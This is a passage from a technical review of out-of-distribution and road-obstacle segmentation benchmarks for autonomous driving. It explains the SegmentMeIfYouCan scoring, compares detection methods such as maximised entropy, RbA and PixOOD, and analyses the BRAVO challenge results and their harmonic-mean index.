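Like the Fishyscapes team, Chan and colleagues removed the LostAndFound images in which the hazard is a child or a bicycle. They also dropped some invalid annotations, which reduced the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043. They kept the original labels for the rest and scored only the road and the obstacles.

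The remaining images are easier in that they come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes and show similar roads. They are also repetitive, with one video sequence contributing 18 nearly identical frames, whereas RoadObstacle21 includes at most six from any sequence.

An unfamiliar road surface can strongly affect a detector. Learned embedding density, which did well on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes, had an AP of 61.7% on one obstacle set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, but only 0.8% on the other, RoadObstacle21, where chance is 0.3%. The method flags whatever is rare in the training images, and gravel and brick roads are rare in Cityscapes. The AP of maximum softmax probability fell much less, from 30.1% to 15.7%.

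MC dropout and a deep ensemble also did badly on RoadObstacle21, with APs of 3.7% and 1.1%. Both used mutual information as their score, and the paper prints the formula for mutual information with the same sign error as the Fishyscapes paper. If the code also contained the error, these two results would not be a fair test of Bayesian methods.

### How the region scores work

A region, or component, is a group of touching pixels with the same label, counting diagonal contact. The benchmark obtains predicted regions by applying a threshold to the OOD score. By default, it uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level result when checked against the test labels, which a car would not have.

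Chan and colleagues measure how well a detector covers each labelled region with an adjusted intersection over union, called sIoU. Let $k$ be a labelled region, $\hat{K}(k)$ all the predicted regions that touch it, and $A(k)$ the pixels of all other labelled regions. Then

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}.$$

This would be the ordinary IoU without the subtraction of $A(k)$. Suppose two crates of 100 pixels each stand close together, and a detector marks them as one region of 220 pixels that covers both completely. The ordinary IoU for each crate is 100 / 220 = 0.45, because the other crate's pixels count as a mistake. The sIoU removes those pixels from the denominator and gives 100 / 120 = 0.83. The adjustment makes sense for driving because a car has to avoid the area the crates cover, however many there are.

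False alarms need a separate measure, because a predicted region that touches no labelled region never enters the sIoU. For a predicted region $\hat{k}$, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its pixels that lie on any labelled region:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|},$$

where $K(\hat{k})$ is the union of the labelled regions it touches. In the example, this is 200 / 220 = 0.91.

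A threshold $\tau$ turns both measures into counts. A labelled region is a true positive if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and a false negative otherwise. A predicted region is a false positive if its PPV is at most $\tau$. The component F1 score combines the counts:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}.$$

The benchmark averages F1 over eleven sIoU thresholds, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. The detector in the example gets a perfect 1 at every threshold. With ordinary IoU instead of sIoU, both crates would count as missed at thresholds of 0.50 and above.

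Splitting one object into pieces does not by itself create false positives. If a detector marks 60 of a crate's 100 pixels in three separate pieces and nothing else, the sIoU is 0.6 and each piece has a PPV of 1. Stray regions elsewhere on the road lower the score much more than splitting does.

Suppose a detector marks all 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 perfectly but also leaves three specks of 60 pixels each on the road in every image. Obstacles cover about 2,500 of the 1920 by 1080 pixels in an average image, so 93% of the flagged pixels are still correct. The detector can therefore have an excellent AP, but the 981 specks all count as false positives and lower its component F1 to 44%.

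### Image resynthesis and road inpainting

Of the methods tested in 2021, those that score a single network's confidence did poorly on both tracks. Image resynthesis, the predecessor of SynBoost, did much better, and its training used no unknown objects. Both methods generate a street image from the predicted label map and compare it with the original, but only SynBoost uses softmax entropy and similar maps to focus the comparison.

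On the anomaly track, resynthesis had an AP of 52.3%, compared with 28.0% for maximum softmax probability, and an FPR95 of 25.9%, compared with 72.0%. But its component F1 was only 12.9%, and at a threshold of 0.5 it produced 1,225 false positive regions in 100 images. The generated image probably also differs from the photograph in many places without anomalies, and the network that compares them has to learn which differences indicate anomalies.

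Road inpainting, a variant for obstacles, assumes that the road area is already known, moves a window across it, and fills in each patch with what road would look like there. An obstacle disappears from the filled-in version, so comparing that version with the original image reveals it. Road inpainting and SynBoost had almost the same component F1 on the obstacle track (40.2% and 40.4%), although SynBoost's AP was much higher (70.3% against 52.6%).

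### Maximised entropy and outlier exposure

The best method of 2021 on both tracks was maximised entropy, a form of outlier exposure. It takes a network that can already segment streets and trains it a little further on a mixture of Cityscapes images and stand-in images. The stand-ins are everyday photographs from COCO that show none of the Cityscapes classes. The training objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{streets}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-ins}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right],$$

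where $y$ is the correct class of a street pixel and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the stand-ins. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all classes have the same probability. With 19 classes, it is 2.94 for an even distribution and 5.58 for one that gives 95% to a single class and divides the rest equally. The network thus learns to be undecided about things that are not on its list, and softmax entropy then serves as the OOD score.

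This method reached an AP of 85.5% on the anomaly track and 85.1% on the obstacle track. It lowered mIoU on Cityscapes by one point. It took about a second per image on the hardware Chan and colleagues used, no longer than maximum softmax probability. SynBoost took twice as long, and MC dropout took nearly 20 seconds.

These results don't separate the effect of the stand-ins from other differences between methods. In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues tested that effect more directly by comparing the same network with and without outlier exposure. With exposure, the AP of softmax entropy rose from 42.7% to 81.5% on RoadObstacle21 and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, while mIoU fell by about two points. So most of the gain seems to come from the stand-ins.

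It is less clear whether the network has learned to recognise unfamiliar objects in general. Shoeb and colleagues warn that it may adapt to the stand-in objects used in training, and ask whether similar objects still count as out-of-distribution.

The results by object type on the anomaly track support the worry. COCO includes ten kinds of animal, and maximised entropy had an AP of 92.2% on images with animals, 79.0% with vehicles and 51.6% with other objects. Maximum softmax probability, which used no stand-ins, scored about the same on all three groups (25.2%, 30.2% and 26.1%), so the animals were not simply easier to find. However, the group with other objects has only 11 images, and even there maximised entropy outscored every other method.

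Outlier exposure doesn't guarantee a good result either. PEBAL, which also trains on pasted stand-ins, has an AP of 5.0% on the obstacle track. PixOOD reaches 88.9% without any stand-ins, but its features come from a large pretrained network whose training data probably included most kinds of everyday object in some form.

### RbA: objects that no mask claims

Four of the five obstacle-track methods with the highest AP in the 2025 survey build on Mask2Former, and the highest of all is RbA, short for "rejected by all". Mask2Former proposes $N$ masks, each with a strength $m_i$ between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and gives each mask a probability $p_i(k)$ for every known class $k$, plus one for "none". The support for class $k$ at a pixel is

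$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)\,m_i,$$

and the RbA score is

$$s_{\text{RbA}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(q_k).$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, the values $q_k$ don't have to sum to one, so a pixel can have little support for any class. The function tanh keeps very strong support for one class from dominating the sum. Three pixels with three classes (road, sidewalk and car) show how this works:

| Pixel | Support $q$ | RbA score |
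|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | (0.95, 0, 0) | −0.74 |
| Border of road and sidewalk | (0.48, 0.48, 0) | −0.89 |
| Unknown object | (0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | −0.10 |

The border gets the lowest score because the support for its two classes adds up, so RbA avoids the false alarms that softmax produces there. RbA still misses an unknown object if the network confidently covers it with a mask for a known class. Training with stand-in objects reduces this risk by lowering the network's outputs for them. In the survey, this training raised RbA's AP on the obstacle track from 87.9% to 95.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%.

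Mask-based methods can wrongly flag an entire region and overlook small objects, as Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The leaderboard versions of RbA and two related methods also use a feature extractor with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

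### AP has almost run out of room

The table shows how results on the obstacle track have improved. All values are percentages taken from the survey. It lists 25 methods in total, and the official leaderboard may have newer entries.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 15.7 | 16.60 | 6.3 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.7 | 4.70 | 8.4 |
| SynBoost | 71.3 | 3.15 | 37.6 |
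| Maximised entropy | 85.1 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
| LR | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 |
| EAM | 92.9 | 0.52 | 75.6 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 0.16 | 77.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.2 | 0.20 | 68.2 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 |

The component F1 values should not be mixed with those of 2021. Maximised entropy has 54.2% in the results table of the original paper and 48.5% in the survey. Its average sIoU and PPV are the same in both, so the detections probably did not change, only the way of averaging F1. (The running text of the 2021 paper gives 49%, which fits the survey better than the paper's own table.)

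The six best methods by AP lie within about three points of each other, but their component F1 ranges from 43.3% to 78.4%. UEM ranks second by AP but has a lower F1 than maximised entropy, whose AP is nine points lower. Among these methods, AP rank is therefore now almost no guide to how cleanly a method marks obstacles.

FPR95 still shows real progress. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, about 28% of the pixels flagged by maximised entropy are obstacles, compared with about 78% for RbA. That is a large difference for a planner deciding whether to brake, though the two methods are only ten points apart in AP.

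In *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, Zhao (2024) argues that applying thresholds to pixel scores produces fragmented masks, which are hardly useful because nobody can locate the object from them. The proposed method, S2M, uses the pixel scores only to draw a box around each suspected object. A general segmentation model then outlines whatever is in the box.

LR, which has the highest F1 in the table, does without pixel scores altogether. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, describe the method as follows:

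1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, receives a grid of points and outlines whatever it finds at each of them.
2. The method discards poor or duplicate masks and those outside the road.
3. It describes each remaining mask by 2,048 numbers taken from inside SAM.
4. It compares these numbers with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, and flags the mask if it is more likely to be an obstacle.

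The comparison is a likelihood ratio,

$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{free}}(x)},$$

and the method flags every mask with a ratio above 1, so nobody has to tune a threshold. The team estimated the two densities in three ways, and the simplest, based on distances to the nearest stored examples, worked best.

The F1 of 78.4% may partly reflect the choice of stored obstacles. They come from an internal dataset that a test vehicle recorded on real roads, so they may resemble the test obstacles more closely than COCO photographs do. Other groups can't check this without the data. SAM creates masks only where it receives a point, so it may miss a small object between grid points. The three people who wrote the survey that ranks LR first by F1 also worked on LR, though the benchmark computes the scores by a fixed procedure.

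Hölle and colleagues estimate the same kind of ratio for single pixels. They leave the segmentation network unchanged and train a small classifier to tell street features from those of pasted stand-ins for unknown objects. If the two kinds of features are equally common in training, the ratio is the classifier's probability for "unknown" divided by its probability for "known", so a 0.9 probability of "unknown" gives a ratio of 9. The classifier also estimates how much evidence it has, because the stand-ins only approximate real unknown objects and because rare classes such as bicycles are easy to confuse with them. Over five datasets, the method averaged an AP of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 2.5%, the lowest average FPR95 in the comparison.

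Progress on the anomaly track also seems to have slowed. In July 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reported an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on this track, about the same as Maskomaly, a method from 2023. Neither method needs retraining on unknown objects.

Shoeb and colleagues call the available datasets saturated and ask for new ones with moving and partly hidden objects. "Saturated" is a fair description of AP on RoadObstacle21, but it less clearly describes AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the highest value in their survey is 85.4%, or component F1 on either dataset.

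### Some roads are much harder than others

The overall AP also hides large differences between road settings. Chan and colleagues broke down the results of 2021 as follows, in per cent.

| Setting | Images | Maximum softmax | Road inpainting | Maximised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Dark asphalt with leaves | 47 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 96.9 |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 43.4 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
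| Bricks | 39 | 32.7 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Cracked road beside snow | 40 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 77.1 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 83.1 | 64.3 |
| Sun reflected off a wet road | 72 | 2.1 | 29.4 | 43.2 |
| Night (extra images) | – | 6.0 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Snowstorm (extra images) | – | 1.6 | 55.3 | 30.5 |

Methods can be compared fairly within a row, but the rows are not strictly comparable because obstacles may be smaller in some settings, which changes the chance level. Road inpainting did better than maximised entropy on the motorway, at night and in snowstorms, although its overall AP was more than 30 points lower. A developer choosing between the two by overall AP would have picked the worse one for a motorway at night.

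### Does it make sense to score only the road?

Chan and colleagues restrict the obstacle track to the road because objects there endanger the car, and because this lets them evaluate obstacles without interference from the rest of the image. They can also label obstacles without deciding what every object beside the road is.

Shoeb and colleagues object that providing the road area makes the task too easy, because finding obstacles then only requires separating foreground from background, without interpreting the rest of the scene. Several methods, including LR and road inpainting, exploit this directly. A car would have to get the road area from another network, which can make mistakes. If that network excludes a large crate from the road because it looks like a wall, a detector that searches only the road will miss the crate.

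The rule has a sizeable effect on scores, as PixOOD's results on the two ISSU tests showed. It is still reasonable for obstacle detection, because many of the false alarms outside the road would matter little to a car that knows where the road is. But the results don't measure the performance of a complete system, which would also have to find the road.

The labelling rule is another limitation because it covers only objects that the road surrounds in the image. It excludes a fallen tree that spans the road and a trailer tall enough to hide the horizon. The largest obstacle in the set covers less than 4% of its image.

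The anomaly track avoids the restriction, but its images have a viewpoint problem. Shoeb and colleagues' survey excludes the older dataset that RoadAnomaly21 extends, because its photographs show the road from heights and angles that a car's camera would not have. The new images also come from the web, so many of them probably have the same problem.

### Deleting small regions

Before computing the region scores, the default procedure deletes every predicted region smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track or 500 on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues introduced this rule to remove specks that would otherwise count as false positives. The smallest labelled regions in their data have 18 pixels on the obstacle track and 122 on the anomaly track, so the rule can delete a perfect detection, even though they say they chose the thresholds to match the sizes of these regions.

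The effect on the obstacle track is large. The table shows region counts for the 2021 edition at a threshold of 0.5, first without the rule and then with it.

| Method | False positives | Missed obstacles | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 4,789 → 586 | 127 → 131 | 9.3% → 40.2% |
| SynBoost | 1,432 → 363 | 185 → 185 | 19.2% → 40.4% |
| Maximised entropy | 758 → 158 | 177 → 177 | 30.3% → 54.2% |

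Shoeb and colleagues argue that the rule may underrate methods that can find very small objects, and that it hides scattered false alarms. The results support the second criticism, since the rule removes four fifths of maximised entropy's stray regions. They offer little support for the first, at least for methods of 2021, which lost almost no correct detections but missed most of the smallest obstacles anyway. The rule would matter more for a better detector, and small regions are often distant objects, which a car has to notice early to have time to stop.

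On the anomaly track the rule changed little, except for the ensemble, whose false positives fell from more than 1.5 million to about 1,500. Participants can also skip this default rule by submitting their own masks. Chan and colleagues encourage this, and recommend the default only for methods that have no better way to clean up their output. Comparing a method that uses the default with one that doesn't therefore partly compares their clean-up steps.

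### Why a high score does not certify a system

Chan and colleagues warn that readers could mistake the benchmark for a safety guarantee. They state that it cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment, because its datasets are far too small to represent every type of unknown object. They also see a risk that researchers will gradually tailor their methods to the benchmark, even though its labels are private.

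A test with 388 obstacles is too small to establish a very low miss rate. Even if a detector found all of them, and they were a random sample of the obstacles that cars meet, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.8%, or one obstacle in 130, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater because the team chose the 31 types of object from what was available and placed them on the road by hand.

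## BRAVO: accuracy, calibration and unknown objects in one score

SegmentMeIfYouCan ranks methods only by how well they find unknown objects or obstacles, so a method can rank highly even if it mislabels cars and pedestrians in the rain. The BRAVO challenge tests each model on both abilities and combines the results into one number, the BRAVO index. Researchers at valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo, ran it for a workshop at the 2024 ECCV computer vision conference. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100 submissions. The winning model was a single linear layer on top of a large pretrained network.

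### Two tracks and six test subsets

Track 1 allowed participants to train only on Cityscapes. Track 2 allowed a mix of seven datasets: Cityscapes, BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, the India Driving Dataset, WildDash 2, and the synthetic GTA5 and SHIFT. Models in both tracks predict the 19 Cityscapes classes. The test images fall into six subsets:

| Subset | Content | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | real fog, night, rain and snow | – |
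| SMIYC | real scenes with unknown objects, from SegmentMeIfYouCan | – |
| Synrain | artificial raindrops on the lens | 500 |
| Synobjs | artificial objects of 26 unknown kinds | 656 |
| Synflare | artificial light flares | 308 |
| Out-of-context | road and sidewalk replaced by random backgrounds | 329 |

The organisers made the last four by altering the 500 Cityscapes validation images, so some streets appear more than once, as in Fishyscapes Static. The original labels are public, so developers may have already tuned their models on these streets.

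Participants submit a class and one confidence value for each pixel. According to the organisers' repository, *BRAVO Challenge* (2024), these values must be comparable across all images of a subset. One threshold therefore applies to the whole subset, unlike in CAOS, where per-image thresholds inflate the scores.

### Nine measures and three harmonic means

A pixel is invalid if an unknown object or the brightest part of a flare covers what was there, and valid otherwise. (ACDC's own measure uses "invalid" for pixels that people could not recognise.) Six semantic measures apply to the valid pixels of every subset except SMIYC:

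- mIoU
- expected calibration error (ECE)
- AUROC for separating correct from incorrect labels by confidence
- FPR95, here the share of mistakes that still pass a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct pixels
- AUPR-Success, the average precision for finding correct pixels by high confidence
- AUPR-Error, the average precision for finding mistakes by low confidence.

On SMIYC and synobjs, three OOD measures (AP, AUROC and FPR95) assess how well a model separates invalid pixels from valid ones, with low confidence as the OOD score. Pixels hidden by a flare count in neither group, so these measures don't penalize a model that labels them "road" with full confidence.

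The harmonic mean of $n$ values is

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}.$$

The semantic score is the harmonic mean of the six semantic measures, and the OOD score is that of the three OOD measures. ECE and FPR95 enter as one minus their value, so that higher is always better. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two scores. For the winner, with 69.8 and 88.1, it is

$$\frac{2 \times 69.8 \times 88.1}{69.8 + 88.1} = 77.9.$$

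### DINOv2 with a linear layer

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and computes a list of features for each. It learned these features from a very large image collection without labels. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, turned it into a segmentation model:

1. A linear layer converts each patch's features into 19 raw outputs, one per class.
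2. Interpolation enlarges the coarse grid of outputs to the size of the image.
3. The largest softmax probability determines the label and serves as the confidence.

They then trained the whole network on Cityscapes, changing the pretrained part ten times more slowly than the new layer.

Nothing in this design is specific to unknown objects. The OOD score is maximum softmax probability, a baseline that had an AP of 28.0% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan with an older network. With DINOv2, the same score had an average AP of 81.7% over SMIYC and synobjs. The tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the older network's features were a bigger problem than the choice of OOD score.

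The table compares the team's own variants. S, B, L and g are model sizes from smallest to largest, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | mIoU | Semantic | OOD | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 L, 8, linear | 76.7 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 L, 16, linear | 75.9 | 70.8 | 84.8 | 77.2 |
| DINOv2 g, 16, linear | 77.6 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2 B, 16, linear | 71.7 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
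| DINOv2 S, 16, linear | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2 g, 16, Mask2Former | 78.2 | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| DeiT III S, 16, linear | 44.9 | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |

DeiT III is a vision transformer pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet-1K. It has the same size, patches and linear layer as DINOv2 S, but its index is 15.8 points lower, mostly because its OOD score is lower. This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but it does not show whether DINOv2's larger image collection or its training without labels made the difference, because the two models differ in both.

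Increasing the model size up to L improved unknown-object detection but barely changed the semantic score. Smaller patches also raised the OOD score. Kerssies and colleagues attribute this to finer detail, which separates an object more cleanly from its surroundings.

### PixOOD: distance to known patches

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024), in *PixOOD*, also use DINOv2, but leave its weights unchanged and add an explicit model of what known patches look like. They use no stand-in unknown objects in training. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe the steps:

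1. DINOv2 computes the features $z$ of each patch.
2. A small network converts them into a raw output $f_c(z)$ for each class $c$.
3. During training, a clustering procedure summarises the patches of each class by 1,000 typical examples, called prototypes. For a new patch, the method measures the distance $d_c(z)$ to the nearest prototype of each class.
4. The pair $(f_c, d_c)$ is a point in a plane. A normal distribution fitted to the training patches indicates how common such a point is for class $c$. The method divides this density by a reference density for unknown patches, which gives a likelihood ratio $r_c$.
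5. A lookup table converts the ratio into $F_c(r_c)$, the share of training patches of that class with a ratio no higher than this one.

The OOD score is then

$$s = 1 - \max_c F_c(r_c).$$

Suppose a patch of a mattress has a higher ratio than 2% of the road patches in training, 1% of the sidewalk patches and none of the others. Its score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.95 would flag it, along with at most about 5% of the training patches. A developer can therefore set the false alarm rate without examples of unknown objects, as long as new streets resemble the training streets.

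Vojíř and colleagues reported that PixOOD had the best results on four of seven datasets. But it depends heavily on being given the location of the road, as its ISSU results also showed. De Martino and colleagues built a version with a smaller DINOv2 network, which had an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8% on the road area of LostAndFound. When they scored the whole image, AP fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70.5%. This test is somewhat unfair, because with LostAndFound's coarse labels, every alarm beside the road counts as false, even if it marks a real unknown object. Still, the alarms cover too large an area for most of it to be unknown objects.

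### How large was the winner's lead?

The second-placed team, PixOOD, has a best index of 61.2 in the official results, 16.7 points behind the winner. The first version of the paper by Vu and colleagues gave the gap as 10.1 points, although its table already showed 61.2. The later revision corrected the text.

The smaller figure comes from an additional entry, "PixOOD YOLO", which Kerssies and colleagues list at 67.8. Its scores equal those of one PixOOD variant on SMIYC and synobjs and those of another on the other four subsets, so it seems to have used one model for images with unknown objects and a different one for the rest. This raised the index by 6.6 points over the better variant without any new model. A car could not switch models this way, because there is no way to know in advance whether the next image contains an unknown object.

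### What the harmonic mean rewards

The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the semantic and OOD scores, which stays close to the lower of the two. A team from McGill University tested HMSA, a segmentation network with a semantic score of 70.6, higher than the winner's, but an OOD score of 24.2. SegFormer, one of the organisers' baselines, scored 45.3 and 49.2. The ordinary averages are almost the same, 47.4 for HMSA and 47.3 for SegFormer, but the BRAVO indices are 36.0 and 47.1. This makes sense for driving, where labelling ordinary scenes accurately does not compensate for failing to detect an unexpected object such as a mattress.

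The harmonic mean is more of a problem within the semantic score. The winner's lowest value is AUPR-Error, at 40.0%, so one more point of AUPR-Error would raise its semantic score about 3.7 times as much as one more point of mIoU. Inaccurate models can also reach a high AUPR-Error more easily, because its chance level is the share of mislabelled pixels. Kerssies and colleagues found that their more accurate models tended to have lower AUPR-Error, and suggest this may be because mistakes are rarer.

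The three official PixOOD variants show how much this can matter. The first is the published method. The second replaces the small network in step 2 with the decoder of DeepLabv3, a predecessor of DeepLab-v3+. The third takes the labels and raw outputs from a complete DeepLabv3 network, which has its own older feature extractor.

| PixOOD variant | mIoU | AUPR-Error | Semantic | OOD | BRAVO index |
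|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 64.8 | 22.4 | 40.4 | 79.1 | 53.5 |
| DeepLabv3 decoder | 69.3 | 23.5 | 46.1 | 83.5 | 59.4 |
| Complete DeepLabv3 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |

The third variant has the highest index despite having the lowest segmentation accuracy and the lowest OOD score. Its confidence separated correct from incorrect pixels better than the published method's (an AUROC of 84.0% against 73.1%), so its semantic score is not only an artefact. But AUPR-Error alone accounts for more than half of the gap between its semantic score and the published method's. The second variant is the better choice for labelling streets correctly and finding unknown objects.

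The choice of mean also affects the gap between the Mask2Former decoder and the linear layer. With the largest DINOv2 model, they scored 64.5 and 76.1 respectively. If ordinary averages replaced all the harmonic means, they would score about 81.4 and 81.8, and the winner would still lead with about 83.3.

### One confidence value for two purposes

The single confidence value has to flag both mislabelled known pixels and unknown objects. Suppose an image has 900 correctly labelled pixels, 80 mislabelled pixels of known classes and 20 pixels of an unknown object. If a model gives low confidence to exactly the 100 pixels whose labels are wrong, in no particular order, it separates right from wrong labels perfectly. But the OOD measures treat the 80 mislabelled known pixels as valid, so flagging them counts as a false alarm, and AP is only about 20%.

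To detect both its ordinary mistakes and unknown objects well, a model has to give the unknown objects even lower confidence than the mistakes. This is possible, but methods designed for one task tend to do badly at the other.

Mask2Former's confidence is the largest of the class supports $q_k$ that RbA also uses, so a pixel that no mask covers gets a low value. Compared with the linear layer on the same DINOv2 model, Mask2Former raised the AP for unknown objects from 74.3% to 84.1% and cut FPR95 from 15.3% to 4.5%. But AUPR-Error fell from 39.3% to 23.2%, and the share of mistakes that passed the 95% threshold rose from 37.6% to 63.6%. Mask2Former also had the highest mIoU of all, so its labels were good, but its confidence was a poor guide to which ones were wrong. This may be because a mask gives nearly uniform confidence to a whole region, including the parts where its label is wrong.

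A baseline built on an older Mask2Former network did even worse, with an AUROC of 47.0% for detecting its own mistakes, slightly below chance. This baseline is listed as "RbA" in one table of the official results and "Mask2Former" in another. If it used the RbA score, the result is unsurprising, because the uncertainty given by that score is low even where road and sidewalk are easy to confuse.

PixOOD's confidence is a pixel's rank among training patches, not the probability that its label is correct, so about half of all ordinary road pixels would have a confidence below 0.5. Before submitting, the team stretched the low end of the scale, mapping 0.05 to 0.8, because the interesting differences lie there and the file format stores only 65,536 levels. That should also have improved calibration by raising the average confidence on ordinary pixels, but the published method still had an ECE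 of 17.6%, compared with 2.0% for the winner.

McGill's ensembles had even larger calibration errors, probably for a technical reason. The team applied softmax to the outputs of HMSA and one or two Mask2Former networks, then averaged them. If Mask2Former's class scores already lay between 0 and 1, a second softmax over 19 classes would reduce even a certain prediction to a confidence of about 0.13. With 95% of the pixels correct, the ensemble's average confidence would then be about 38 points below its accuracy with one such network and 53 points below with two, close to the reported ECEs of 38.6% and 52.7%. Rescaling the final confidence would not change the pixels' order by confidence. It could have raised the larger ensemble's semantic score from 64.3 to roughly 73, above the winner's, but the ensemble's OOD score of 58.2 would still have kept it well behind overall.

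Across all submissions, the semantic and OOD scores had a correlation of −0.05. Many of the submissions are variants from the same few teams, so this result can't be assumed to hold for segmentation models in general. The odd behaviour of AUPR-Error doesn't seem to explain the lack of correlation, because mIoU alone has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the OOD score in the 18 entries that Kerssies and colleagues list. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that performs well in bad weather will also detect unknown objects, and a single index doesn't show which of the two a model does well.

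### Did more training datasets help?

Vu and colleagues were most surprised that training on several datasets did not improve the results. The best index in Track 2 was 62.6, far below the 77.9 in Track 1. The best Track 2 entry used InternImage, another large pretrained network, trained on Mapillary Vistas and Cityscapes. But the DINOv2 team does not appear in the Track 2 results, so the comparison is mostly between networks rather than training data.

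Comparisons within a team are more informative. PixOOD with the DeepLabv3 decoder scored 59.4 in Track 1, after training on Cityscapes, and 60.8 in Track 2, after training on Cityscapes plus a third of BDD100K. Its semantic score rose from 46.1 to 52.3, but its OOD score fell from 83.5 to 72.7. The team also trained on smaller image sections in Track 2, so the data may not be the only cause. McGill's best ensemble scored 61.1 in Track 1 and 58.8 in Track 2. Adding street datasets thus brought no clear overall gain, but other data may still help, as the Track 1 winner was pretrained on a huge image collection before it was trained on Cityscapes.

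### How much do the altered images matter?

The evaluation counts ACDC's four weather conditions separately, so half of the subsets behind each score are artificial. Vu and colleagues correlated the results on the subsets across submissions. The ranking of models on artificial raindrops, flares and random backgrounds was mostly similar to their ranking in real bad weather, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.94. Results on SMIYC had almost no correlation with those on most other subsets, but a correlation of 0.69 with those on synobjs. Testing on artificial objects therefore seems to measure something similar to testing on real ones, although the match is far from perfect.

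The harmonic mean of a model's ACDC and SMIYC results gives a rough index based only on the two real subsets. On this index, DINOv2 L scores about 77 with small patches and 78 with large ones, so the same team would stay first. McGill's ensemble would take second place with about 64, ahead of PixOOD's official entry, which drops to about 54. Which of those two teams came second therefore depended on the artificial images.

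They did not favour the winner, at least. An entry called "Model selection" beat every DINOv2 model on random backgrounds, flares and raindrops. (The text by Kerssies and colleagues names synobjs instead of flares, but their table shows the DINOv2 winner far ahead there, at 76.7 against 58.9.)

### After the 2024 challenge

UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the same test images and added a third track, in which participants could train only on synthetic data. The first deadline was in June 2025, and a second was planned for ICCV later that year. No results paper for this edition seems to have appeared.

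*Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) also uses BRAVO outside the challenge, to test EoMT, which predicts masks as Mask2Former does but without a separate decoder. After training on Cityscapes, EoMT reached an mIoU of 77.2% on BRAVO's shifted images. Mask2Former reached 78.0% with DINOv2 and 69.4% with an older pretrained network. On ordinary Cityscapes images, the three models scored 84.2%, 84.5% and 83.3%, so testing only on Cityscapes would have missed most of the benefit of DINOv2. EoMT's confidence values were also much more reliable than those of Mask2Former with DINOv2, which suggests that predicting masks does not have to produce poor confidence estimates.

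## OoDIS, STU and DriveOSS: separate objects, lidar and sequences

The benchmarks described so far evaluate per-pixel scores on single camera images. A driving system also needs to determine how many objects there are, how far away they are, and whether an object is the same one it detected in the previous frame. OoDIS evaluates objects individually, and STU and DriveOSS use lidar to extend the task to three dimensions. Consistency from frame to frame is still mostly untested, although several datasets contain the necessary sequences.

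### OoDIS: a mask for every object

*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabels three existing test sets so that each unknown object has its own mask and bounding box. It uses 275 test images from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 100 from RoadAnomaly21 and 412 from RoadObstacle21. The main SegmentMeIfYouCan scores use only 327 RoadObstacle21 images, so OoDIS probably includes the 85 night and bad-weather images that Chan and colleagues left out.

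OoDIS labels every sheep in a flock and every box in a stack separately. This raised the count in RoadAnomaly21 from 262 regions to 739 objects. In RoadObstacle21, the count rose from 388 to 557, though the extra images may explain part of the increase. The test labels are private, and participants may train with COCO objects as stand-ins for unknown objects.

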